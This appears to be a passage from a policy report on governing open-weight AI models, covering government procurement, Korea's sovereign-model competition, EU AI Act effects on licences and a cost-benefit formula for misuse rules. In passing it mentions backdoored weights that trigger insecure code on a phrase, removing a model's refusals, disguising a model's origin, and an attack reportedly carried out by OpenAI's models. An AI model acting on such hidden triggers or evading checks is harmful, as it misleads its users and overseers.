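A customer can also use a contract to weaken safeguards. The March draft prohibited systems from refusing government requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. It also required suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep models free of "ideological dogmas", and gave diversity policies as an example. Governments can use contracts to make political demands that they would struggle to get through a legislature, and suppliers who need the business may comply.

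Industry objected, and GSA published a softer version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from American-controlled companies. Contractors could use incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, that posed no security or control risk. The clause would now apply only when a language model processes government data, with an exception for models embedded in common products such as word processors.

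The revised clause sets duties for each type of supplier: the model's developer, its operator, the integrator that adapts it and the company that delivers the finished service. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that these duties reach companies that are not party to the main contract. This arrangement could work for a contractor that pays OpenAI for access to a model. A contractor that has only downloaded a model, like the Lille firm, would have to find a developer willing to sign or persuade the agency to accept the contractor's own assurances. The clause would therefore probably favour models that come with paid support.

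Japan relies more on procedure. In May 2025, its Digital Agency issued guidance for ministries that buy or use generative AI. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, buyers use checklists for the tender and the contract, and an expert board advises on uses that might be high-risk. The guidance does not ban models by country. Under a separate 2018 agreement, ministries seek advice on supply-chain risks before important IT purchases, which lets the government steer them away from a supplier without publicly naming it.

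The UK's Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, lets ministers bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds. But public bodies can download Moonshot's K3 without giving Moonshot a contract, and barring Moonshot would not bar a British firm that builds on K3, because the firm is a different supplier. Official guidance suggests that buyers ask bidders whether their service uses AI, but buyers would have to add their own question about the base model.

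Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely effects before they use it to make or support decisions about people. If the software is proprietary, the department must secure the right to access and test it. With an open-weight model, the department can download and test the model itself, but it would still need access to any software a vendor had built around it.

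### Korea's competition for a national model

The question of which model a supplier has used may not have a simple answer, as Korea found when it made a model's origin a condition of public support. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to develop a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams that August and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the total budget at about $350 million, with chips and training data the most visible part.

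The science ministry said that fine-tuning a foreign model would not count as developing a domestic one, Digital Today reported. This ruled out the Montreal group's method but left much open, because a team might borrow a model's architecture (its design), the code to run it, or its weights.

On 1 January 2026 the head of another AI start-up accused Upstage, one of the five teams, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company now known as Z.ai. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he compared the models' LayerNorm parameters and found a similarity of 96.8% in places. The next day Upstage held a public session where, according to KoreaTechDesk, it showed its training logs, experimental data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the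 model, and it corrected the licence notice. The ministry later cleared Upstage.

Naver Cloud's problem was more serious. It had taken the weights of its model's image and sound encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models and left them unchanged. Encoders are separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers for the main language model. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver for this reason. It also eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score.

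In the ministry's briefing, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team had to initialise the weights (set them to fresh starting values) and then train them itself. It could use open-source code and, as Kan and colleagues add, foreign architectures. But when a journalist asked whether external encoders were always forbidden, Ryu replied that the problem was Naver's use of them frozen. His answer leaves it unclear whether training Alibaba's encoders a little further would have satisfied the rule. The ministry promised to make the standard more specific and to score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves.

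Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider this because the evaluation was over. Kan and colleagues say that the government clarified the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry answered that Naver had never asked about it.

The ministry was entitled to insist on Korean training in a competition meant to build Korean expertise. The rule is less convincing as a security measure, because Alibaba could not withdraw weights that Naver had already downloaded, and Naver said it could replace them at any time. Officials also knew about the encoders because Naver's technical report described them, so eliminating Naver gives future teams a reason to disclose less.

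In the next round, where origin was not the deciding issue, the government dropped Motif Technologies, the start-up that had taken the vacant place, in August. Motif had the best benchmark results of the four remaining teams, 24.6 points out of 40, but came last with both the experts and the users. The scores appear in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*: SK Telecom had 70.6 points out of 100, Upstage 69.9, LG AI Research 69.0 and Motif 65.8. Kan and colleagues criticise the expert review's vague categories and the lack of blind user tests, which may have helped the famous companies. The three remaining teams were to share chips worth about 120 billion won (over $80 million) for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

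Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* on 30 September that the ministry was reviewing the competition and considering a separate company to build a frontier model. The minister said the third round would still go ahead.

### Proving where a model came from

The accusation against Upstage shows how easily a comparison of weights can mislead. The usual way to compare two long lists of numbers is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. LayerNorm parameters rescale the signals inside a model. They normally start at exactly 1 and often stay positive, so two models can look alike in this respect without any connection. If the parameters in each list vary independently around the same average, their similarity is about

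1 / (1 + v²),

where v is the standard deviation divided by the average. A v of 0.18 gives 0.968, so if the accuser's 96.8% was a cosine similarity, unrelated parameters that typically differ from their average by 18% would produce the same figure.

The large tables that hold most of a model's weights are better evidence. They start as random numbers around zero, so the tables of two independently trained models should have a similarity close to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes these numbers only slightly, so a fine-tuned model and its base have a similarity close to 1. If the Toronto firm told the Canadian agency that it had trained its own model, an official with a copy of K3 could probably disprove this in an afternoon. A firm could defeat a simple comparison, though not necessarily a more careful one, by reordering or rescaling parts of the model without changing its answers.

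Developers can merge models that share a base by averaging their weights, which makes it less clear which country the result comes from. If a French company averages its fine-tuned version of a Chinese model with a Korean company's version of the same model, three countries have contributed to the result, and a rule about "the developer" does not specify which of them counts.

Distillation is the hardest case because the new model need not contain any of its teacher's weights. A Korean team could initialise its own weights and train them on millions of answers from GLM, which would apparently satisfy the rule that Ryu described. The model might share GLM's tendencies or political biases, but comparing the weights would not reveal the link. Similar phrasing is only weak evidence of distillation, since so much text on the internet now comes from AI models.

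Training records such as Upstage's are more convincing than a statement of origin because they must be consistent with one another and with the finished model. But only the developer has them, and a foreign developer that gives its weights away has no reason to show these records to a Canadian agency. The agency can realistically ask its own supplier to name the base model and all later modifications, keep a copy of each version, and agree that a false answer breaches the contract.

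How much a model's origin matters depends on the agency's concern. If the concern is data going to China, where the model runs matters more than where it was trained. If the concern is losing access to future versions, the agency needs a product that works with more than one model. Origin matters most when officials fear that the developer has hidden something in the weights, such as a tendency to write insecure code when a particular phrase appears. Tests may miss the trigger, and fine-tuning may not remove the behaviour. This risk makes it easier to justify excluding a developer from defence systems than from a tool that sorts parking complaints.

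### What governments could do by buying together

A purchasing rule binds only the agencies that buy and the firms that sell to them. It can have wider effects when a supplier sells the same product to everyone, because maintaining a separate version for the government costs money. Freshfields expects that American defence suppliers, including subcontractors, will have to certify compliance, and a false certification can lead to heavy penalties. These suppliers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek altogether.

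There seems to be no reliable figure for the public share of AI demand, but a rough estimate is possible. Public purchasing of all kinds amounts to about 13% of GDP in rich countries. The EU, the UK, Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30% of the world's output. If AI spending followed the same pattern, all their governments combined would account for

0.13 × 0.30 ≈ 4%

of the world total. The real share is probably smaller, since AI spending is concentrated in the United States and public agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly. This would be enough to interest a cloud host or a company that builds products for local government. It would give the governments little influence over a developer that earns nothing when they download its model.

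Some analysts have greater hopes for pooled purchasing. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, concludes that a "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese technology built on open models and varied hardware, is viable only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on standards for buying and deploying AI. It also warns of serious collective action problems, and that Washington might respond by making separate deals with individual countries. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) have a more modest goal. They think almost no country can control every layer of AI technology, and recommend using procurement and technical standards to diversify suppliers and make it easier to switch between them.

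Middle powers probably could not dictate terms to developers. The American government, a larger customer than any of them, softened its own clause within about three months. Each middle power also has companies it would like to favour, as Korea's competition shows. Trade law is another constraint. Members of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement must generally treat one another's suppliers equally, except where national security is at stake. All the middle powers above and the United States are members, but China is not.

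Governments could share tests much more easily than contracts. Since February 2026, Australian federal bodies have been required to have policies for considering whether to share their risk assessments through a central service, so that agencies don't repeat each other's work. Several countries could share assessments of open models in the same way, because everyone who downloads a particular version of K3 gets the same file, and a hash can confirm this. If Japan tested that file for insecure code and Canada tested it for bias in French, both results would also be valid in South Korea, and Korean officials who doubted them could rerun the tests.

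## What the rules have changed in the market so far

Because Moonshot gives everyone the same K3 file, Korean officials can rerun a Japanese test of the model, but Moonshot cannot easily adapt it to one country's law. A developer that faces a new rule in one market can change its model for everyone, make a local version, withhold the model from that market, or change nothing and risk a fine.

By December 2026, the EU's rules had visibly affected some licences and a small amount of documentation, but there was no clear case of a developer changing an open model's weights because of them. The evidence is thin, partly because the European Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months.

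### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

The broadest evidence comes from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a University of Passau study published in November. The researchers searched Hugging Face for references to the AI Act, covering all public models, datasets and demo applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's fining powers began. Their main source was about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which owners describe their uploads. They also searched over a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages, the short notes that record changes to a repository.

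The researchers searched the cards for the Act's name, its official number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two of them separately classified the 2,000 results, agreeing on 95% and then discussing the rest. Many results were irrelevant, often because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. That left 1,394 relevant cards, or 0.033% of all the cards searched. For models alone, 1,012 of two million cards were relevant, or about 0.05%.

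| What the card does | Number of cards |
|---|---|
| Claims compliance or says who is responsible for it | 1,129 |
| Uses the Act as subject matter, such as for a chatbot that answers legal questions | 137 |
| Offers a tool for checking or documenting compliance | 116 |
| Says that the Act does not apply | 9 |
| Reports a possible breach | 3 |

Most statements in the first row are very short. Some owners say they comply without explaining how, and others tell European users that compliance is the users' responsibility. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training used less than 10^23 FLOP, although that threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

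Users hardly police one another either. Only 41 discussions mentioned the Act, and 15 of those alleged a breach. One person started ten of the 15, and other users reported that person for spam in three of those ten.

The 0.033% figure does not measure compliance. A developer can publish a copyright policy and a training-data summary without naming the Act, or put them on its own website, and a developer that names the Act may still be breaking it. The researchers counted only cards in English and could not include gated repositories, which people can open only after accepting the owner's terms. Some owners may have restricted access because of the Act.

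The total also includes a huge number of repositories that the Act's model rules never covered. Many of the two million models are probably small or lightly modified versions of other models, and the one-third rule exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model. A better test would check only the original models above 10^23 FLOP for the required documents. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, but they also conclude that the gap they found needs immediate action, a conclusion their data don't really support.

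Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared their licence in a machine-readable form. A developer without a suitable licence cannot use the open-source exemption, so some developers who believe they are exempt are probably wrong. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check automatically whether a repository needs documentation and to prompt its owner if it does. This would reach far more small developers than another set of guidelines from Brussels. Nvidia confirmed in September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and it could afford to build the tool.

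### Stable Diffusion 2

One of the discussions concerns the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, image models from 2022. Their developer wrote that it had deprecated both to tidy up its range of models and "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026".

This is the most direct evidence that the Act has made an open model less available, but it isn't strong. The developer, Stability AI, already had newer models and may have wanted to retire the older ones anyway. It also had until August 2027 to comply. Writing documentation for a model that earns nothing may not have been worth the effort.

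The withdrawal also removed the official download for people outside the EU. Users can still repost their copies, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers have instead kept a model available elsewhere and used the licence to exclude Europeans. Meta did this with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, but only for the multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the restriction, which covers the whole Llama 4 family because all the models are multimodal. The policy gives no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, except as end users of products that contain the models.

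Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the restriction depends on where a company is based. The Toronto firm could build its claims product on Llama 4, using developers in its own EU office, and sell it to the insurer in Lyon, but a competitor in Lille could not build the same product. The restriction puts European developers at a disadvantage while doing little to keep the models away from European users. Since Meta expressly allows products for the EU market, it has probably not excluded the EU clearly enough to pass the provider's duties on to the Toronto firm.

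The Chinese company Tencent went further. Its licence for the image model HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) does not cover the EU, the UK or South Korea, and forbids anyone to use or distribute the model there or to display pictures made with it. The Toronto firm could not sell a product built on the model in Lyon, and a Canadian designer could not put one of its pictures on a poster in Seoul.

The timing of these exclusions and the choice of countries suggest legal worries beyond the AI Act. When Meta announced its restriction in July 2024, it complained about the unpredictability of European regulation, and its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over data protection. Tencent had already excluded the same three territories in its December 2024 licence for HunyuanVideo, when the UK had no general AI law and Korea's parliament was still about three weeks from passing the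 AI Basic Act. Data protection and copyright law seem more likely reasons, though Tencent's licence includes no explanation.

### What happened to the exclusions in 2026

Both companies released major open models without these restrictions in the summer of 2026.

| Release | Who or where the licence excludes | Can a foreign firm sell a product built on it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 multimodal models, September 2024 | People and companies based in the EU | Yes |
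| HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | EU, UK, South Korea | No |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | People and companies based in the EU | Yes |
| HunyuanImage 3.0, September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea | No |
| Hy3, July 2026 | Nobody | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Nobody | Yes |

Tencent published a preview of its language model Hy3 in April under its own community licence. In early July, it released the full model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* calls this a significant reversal because the preview had geographical restrictions. On the model's Hugging Face discussion page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and removing the block. Tencent has since begun working with the e-commerce company Cafe24 to offer Hy3 in South Korea, which its earlier licences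 excluded.

Meta first moved away from open weights, releasing its new model Muse Spark in April as a closed model in every country, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). On 10 August, it released a smaller multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The older licences have not changed, so a company in Lille still has no right to build on Llama 4.

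Tencent lifted its restriction less than a month before the Commission could start fining model developers, and Meta lifted its own eight days after that power began. Competition explains the change more plausibly than the AI Act does. If fear of the Act had been the main reason for the exclusions, the companies would have had more reason to keep them in 2026 than in 2024. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. Excluding European companies puts a model at a disadvantage against rivals they can legally use.

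The Act may even have encouraged the new licences. Tencent's older terms failed the Act's open-source test because they excluded whole territories and required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Apache 2.0 passes. If Hy3 is not a systemic-risk model, Tencent therefore owes the EU only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. According to Tencent's *Hy3* page, the model has 21 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP only after

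10^25 / (6 × 2.1 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^13 tokens,

or 79 trillion. This is more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so Hy3 is very probably below the threshold. Tencent has not said that the exemption influenced its choice, but the incentive is real, and it favours licences that leave businesses elsewhere freer too.

### Use in excluded territories

There seem to be no figures on how many people used these models in places where the licence forbade it. Public download counts are little help because, for example, the page for Tencent's *Hy3 preview* shows 60,712 downloads in a month but not which countries they came from.

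Developers can also ask a hub to enforce an exclusion. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face's pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models barred downloads from the EU. Such a block applies only to the official pages, and Europeans can easily get around it.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from people who took the licence seriously. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, an EU resident, asked on a forum whether it was legal to make videos with HunyuanVideo and post them on YouTube, or whether to leave the model alone. In *License...?*, CyborgPaloma, who uses AI as a disability aid, was unwilling to expose other users to the legal risk of Tencent's image licence. People who ignore licences have no reason to ask such questions in public, so forum posts can't show how common unlicensed use is, but they suggest that the exclusions deter some careful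 users.

### The code of practice and training-data summaries

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that do not sign it have to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

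The table shows where the main developers with open-weight models stood when the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused publicly | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Z.ai |

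Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The company still had to meet its duties under the Act, and it released Muse Glimmer to Europeans a year later.

A signature is weak evidence that the rules have changed a company's open models. Google and OpenAI earn a lot from closed models in the EU and would probably have signed even if they had never published any weights. It matters more that the Chinese companies have not signed, because they develop the strongest open models and most of the popular ones. They may comply without signing, but outsiders have less to check them against.

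Training-data summaries are a better test because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one, even if its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Swiss consortium mentioned earlier has published a summary for its model, Apertus, and Hugging Face has done so for its small model, SmolLM3. Both had already disclosed most of their training data, so the summaries required little more of them.

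Commercial developers have been slower to comply. In August 2026 the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which suggests that many did not comply during the first year, when the Commission could not fine them. The new powers could have a measurable effect, since anyone can count the developers that publish summaries in the following months.

Muse Glimmer shows how difficult such checks still are. NVIDIA's page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists the names and sizes of the training datasets as undisclosed. Under the EU's template, developers name the main public datasets and the websites from which they took the most data. Meta may have published a separate summary for the EU, but a European business relying on NVIDIA's page would not find it there.

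### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to countries that have not adopted them. A company that must meet a strict rule to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. If this happened with open models, Canadians would benefit from European safety rules without Canada having to pass its own.

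Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, which hold only partly for a model that people can download free of charge.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to leave | Paid APIs, cloud services and support | Downloads, which earn nothing directly |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Companies with European assets or customers | Developers with neither |
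| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Systemic-risk models | Most smaller open-source models |
| The people the rules protect cannot easily move outside their scope | Businesses such as the insurer in Lyon | Private users, who can get the file from anywhere |
| One worldwide version is cheaper than several | The weights | Licences, download blocks and some documents |

It would be expensive for Moonshot to train one version of K3 for Europe and another for everyone else. Even if it did, people would copy the unrestricted version into the EU. Developers therefore have little room to meet a rule about the weights, such as a duty to filter dangerous training data, with a local version. A developer that complies at all will probably release the compliant version everywhere.

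The developer of an open-weight model can leave a market by adding a sentence to the licence and perhaps blocking downloads there. A carmaker that leaves the EU loses all its sales there, whereas Meta could withhold its multimodal Llama models from European companies and continue selling them advertising. Making a second version of a model for the EU is expensive, which would otherwise give developers a strong reason to follow EU rules everywhere. Being able to exclude the EU so easily undermines this Brussels effect.

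Developers that exclude Europe lose users who would build tools for their models, report faults and, in some cases, become paying customers. The positive response to Hy3's new licence suggests that Tencent had been missing some of these benefits. But the EU places only light requirements on most open models, so two companies' decisions to drop their exclusions don't show that they would accept an expensive safety measure to stay in the European market.

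The risk of a fine also varies greatly between developers. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the 3% maximum would be about $5 billion, which the EU could collect from Meta's large European business. A small Chinese start-up would face a far lower maximum, and the EU might never collect the fine. Such a company can do nothing and leave its model available to Europeans, which is cheaper than any of the other responses.

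The AI Office also has limited means to change that calculation. The Next Web reports that five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The size of the fines can't matter much until the EU can reliably find breaches.

This makes the Brussels effect most likely for companies that publish weights and also sell services in Europe. In a 2022 study of the draft AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect mainly among large American technology companies with high-risk products. For open models, testing and documentation are the changes most likely to spread, because a developer does the work once and can publish the results. There is still no good evidence that the Act has led any developer to filter its training data or delay the worldwide release of its weights.

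A model hub has fewer ways than a developer to divide its market by country. The clearest example so far of a local rule with worldwide reach comes from Australia. Hugging Face changed its terms for uploaders everywhere after the eSafety Commissioner raised concerns, presumably because separate terms for Australians would have been awkward to write and almost useless in practice.

The term "Brussels effect" also covers governments that copy EU law. Korea's AI Basic Act treats high-impact uses much as the EU's does, but its safety duties very probably do not cover K3, so it adds little to the pressure on Moonshot. If Korea, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia asked for the same tests and documents as the EU, a developer could do the work once for all of them, and would lose more users by refusing. This would strengthen their position, though probably not by enough to make a developer that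 earns little in any of them accept costly changes. A developer can also exclude several territories with little more drafting than it takes to exclude one, as Tencent did with three.

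## Whether downstream rules reduce risk

Anyone can count the licences that changed after the AI Act, but nobody can count the harm that never happened. A simple formula still helps to show where rules on fine-tuners, product builders, deployers and hosts are likely to work:

harm avoided ≈ (total harm × reach × compliance × effectiveness) − harm that moves elsewhere.

Reach is the share of the harm that passes through people or businesses subject to the law. Compliance is the share of that harm for which they comply with the law. Effectiveness is the fraction of the harm that the required measure prevents when they comply, after accounting for people who respond by switching to another tool, host or country.

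### Two cases with invented figures

Suppose that hiring tools built on open models wrongly reject 1,000 applicants a year in Canada, and that a new law requires sellers to test their tools for bias. Domestic firms sell most of the tools, so reach is 90%. If compliance is 70% and the tests prevent half of the wrongful rejections, the law prevents

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 315

of them. Some employers might stop paying for a tool and paste applications into a foreign chatbot instead. If that causes 30 new wrongful rejections, the law still prevents 285, more than a quarter of the total.

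Suppose someone abroad removes K3's refusals, runs the model on their own computers and uses it to attack a Canadian hospital. No Canadian fine-tuner, host or deployer is involved, so reach is zero and even a very strict law would not prevent the attack.

The result is not much better for such attackers as a group. Suppose that foreigners using modified open models cause $100 million of damage in Canada each year, and that 5% of this comes from people who rent computing power from hosts that Canada can regulate. With the same compliance and effectiveness as before, a duty to check customers would prevent

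$100 million × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5 = $1.75 million

of damage. But an attacker whom one host turns away can try another. If this brings back $1.5 million of the damage, the rule saves $250,000, a quarter of one percent of the total. The hiring law does over a hundred times better, entirely because of its reach and because employers have less reason to go elsewhere.

Compliance has to be weighted by harm. If nine firms in ten comply but the tenth causes half the harm, compliance should be counted as 50%. This problem is common because careful firms tend to comply first and have less to correct. Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophes, since a rule that stops nine attempts at a biological attack has still failed if the tenth succeeds. The formula includes only benefits, so a government must separately consider the burden on honest users.

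### How the types of harm compare

| Harm | Reach of downstream rules | Ease of moving elsewhere | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty products and discrimination | High | Low | Faults that regulators found; compliance with one hiring law |
| Sexual imagery | Moderate, through apps, hubs and payment companies | Moderate | Availability of models, not the number of victims |
| Fraud | Low for models; high for banks and phone companies | High | Very little about open models in particular |
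| Cyberattack | Low, except where attackers rent chips | High | What models can do, not what rules prevent |
| Biological misuse | Very low | High for anyone with a private copy | Tests of models and safeguards |

Downstream rules are best suited to consumer and discrimination harms, but those they reach may not comply. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. If compliance with the invented Canadian law were 5%, it would prevent about 20 wrongful rejections, even if no employer switched to a chatbot. The British data protection regulator's audits of recruitment tools are more encouraging, because officials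 looked for faults themselves, but nobody has measured how many applicants benefited.

For sexual imagery, Civitai's deletions provide the best evidence of how many deleted models reappear on other sites. When 404 Media checked, at most about a tenth of the deleted models depicting real people had reappeared on Hugging Face. But one model can produce thousands of images, so the number of victims may have fallen by much more or much less than the number of models.

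Fraud is hard to reduce by regulating models, because a small model on a home computer can write a convincing fake message from a bank. But the money still has to pass through a bank, and since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments whichever model wrote the message, whereas a rule on fine-tuners would have to work against every model a fraudster might use.

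The main disagreement about cyberattacks is over how much a lack of hardware limits attackers. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang, for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), that publishing the weights of the largest Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten Chinese national security with them and the United States already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for threats to China, but a criminal gang needs far less computing power to attack one hospital, and can rent it by the hour or use a stolen account. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Uren expects open models to be capable soon of the kind of attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face. There seems to be no published estimate of how many attacks a host's checks have prevented.

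No publicly known biological attack has involved help from an open model. The case for concern rests on tests, such as the one in which a modified gpt-oss scored above human experts. The case for downstream rules is even weaker, because an attacker needs only one private copy of a model. An attacker also needs physical materials, so checks by companies that make DNA to order may reduce the risk more than anything a model's deployer could do. The UK has published voluntary guidance on such checks.

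### Who should be responsible

One view is that responsibility should fall on whoever controls deployment. AlgorithmWatch took this view of deepfake tools when it said that someone who removes a model's safeguards should answer for the resulting system. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the dispute over open and closed models directs policymakers towards the wrong tools for dealing with misuse. Moonshot doesn't know that the Lyon insurer's tool exists, while the insurer knows which claims the tool decides and can put a clerk in charge of refusals.

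The best objection to making deployers responsible is that they often cannot fix the problem by controlling deployment. The Lille firm cannot examine the 15 trillion tokens used to train the model in its recruitment tool. An attacker with a private copy is its only deployer, so making deployers responsible adds nothing to the criminal law the attacker is already breaking.

Others hold that only action before release matters for the gravest harms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers base how openly they release a model on a rigorous risk assessment, and that governments also invest in preparing society. Cheung and Wang report that the Chinese scholar Huang Li would go further and list the most dangerous models, whose weights developers could not publish. The list would include any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer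 systems.

A change to the weights before release affects every copy of a model, which is a large advantage over downstream rules. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the EU had a 10% chance of persuading Moonshot to add a safeguard that would prevent a fifth of the $100 million of damage. The expected saving would be $2 million, eight times the saving from the Canadian rule on hosts. But no such safeguard is known to work well for hacking, and a rival could release an equally capable model without it a few months later. A ban like Huang's, on any model that can find vulnerabilities, would also cover nearly every good coding model, including the ones that defenders use to repair software.

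Another limit is that no rule on release, upstream or downstream, would affect a model trained in secret. In its published position on open weights, Anthropic says it is most worried about authoritarian governments using AI for military power and repression, and argues that this danger does not depend on whether they publish the weights. The most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese military. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with open ones, but this argument doesn't favour its own business.

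David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, has argued that open models should get no exemption. In a 2023 article in Tech Policy Press, he called them "unsecured" because users can remove their safeguards. In May 2025, Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, doubted that the EU had the staff and expertise to assess Chinese open models. It warned of a loophole in practice even where the AI Act allows a thorough assessment.

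Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and let other countries lead in open models. It also argues that open systems are not inherently less secure. This is true of software faults, which outsiders can find and fix, but much less true of misuse, because the developer can't cut off an abusive user.

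In the EU, ending the exemption would achieve less than Harris suggests, because it already excludes systemic-risk models and high-risk products. Without the exemption, smaller open-source developers would have to write more documentation, and foreign ones would have to appoint a representative. The representative would be useful, but the documentation would do little about models whose refusals have been removed. Hiring evaluators would better address Pacific Forum's concern.

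The last main position is that restrictions harm defenders, researchers and small states more than they harm attackers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, accepts that nobody can control weights after release but says defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. In the formula, this is the question of how much harm moves elsewhere.

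The best evidence for this position is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's models. American models refused to help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Uren reports that GLM-5.2 helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would usually take days.

Closed developers could help such defenders without anyone publishing weights. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, that give leading security firms and researchers access to advanced hacking models. But a security team at a hospital in Adelaide may not qualify, and foreign users can lose access through no fault of their own. One incident also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The argument is strong against banning downloads, since a ban mostly affects people who obey the law, but weak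 against a duty to test a recruitment tool for bias, since defenders don't need to avoid that duty to do their work.

### China's controls on release

A developer's home government can act before the weights are public. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable. In early July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank.

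Chinese legal scholars have been discussing a tiered system. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May:

| Technology | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file details with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core to national security | No open release in principle, or only limited release under strict control |

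On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, and of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. An analyst quoted in the article summarises the tiers as a ban on exporting "core" large models and restrictions on "important" ones. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

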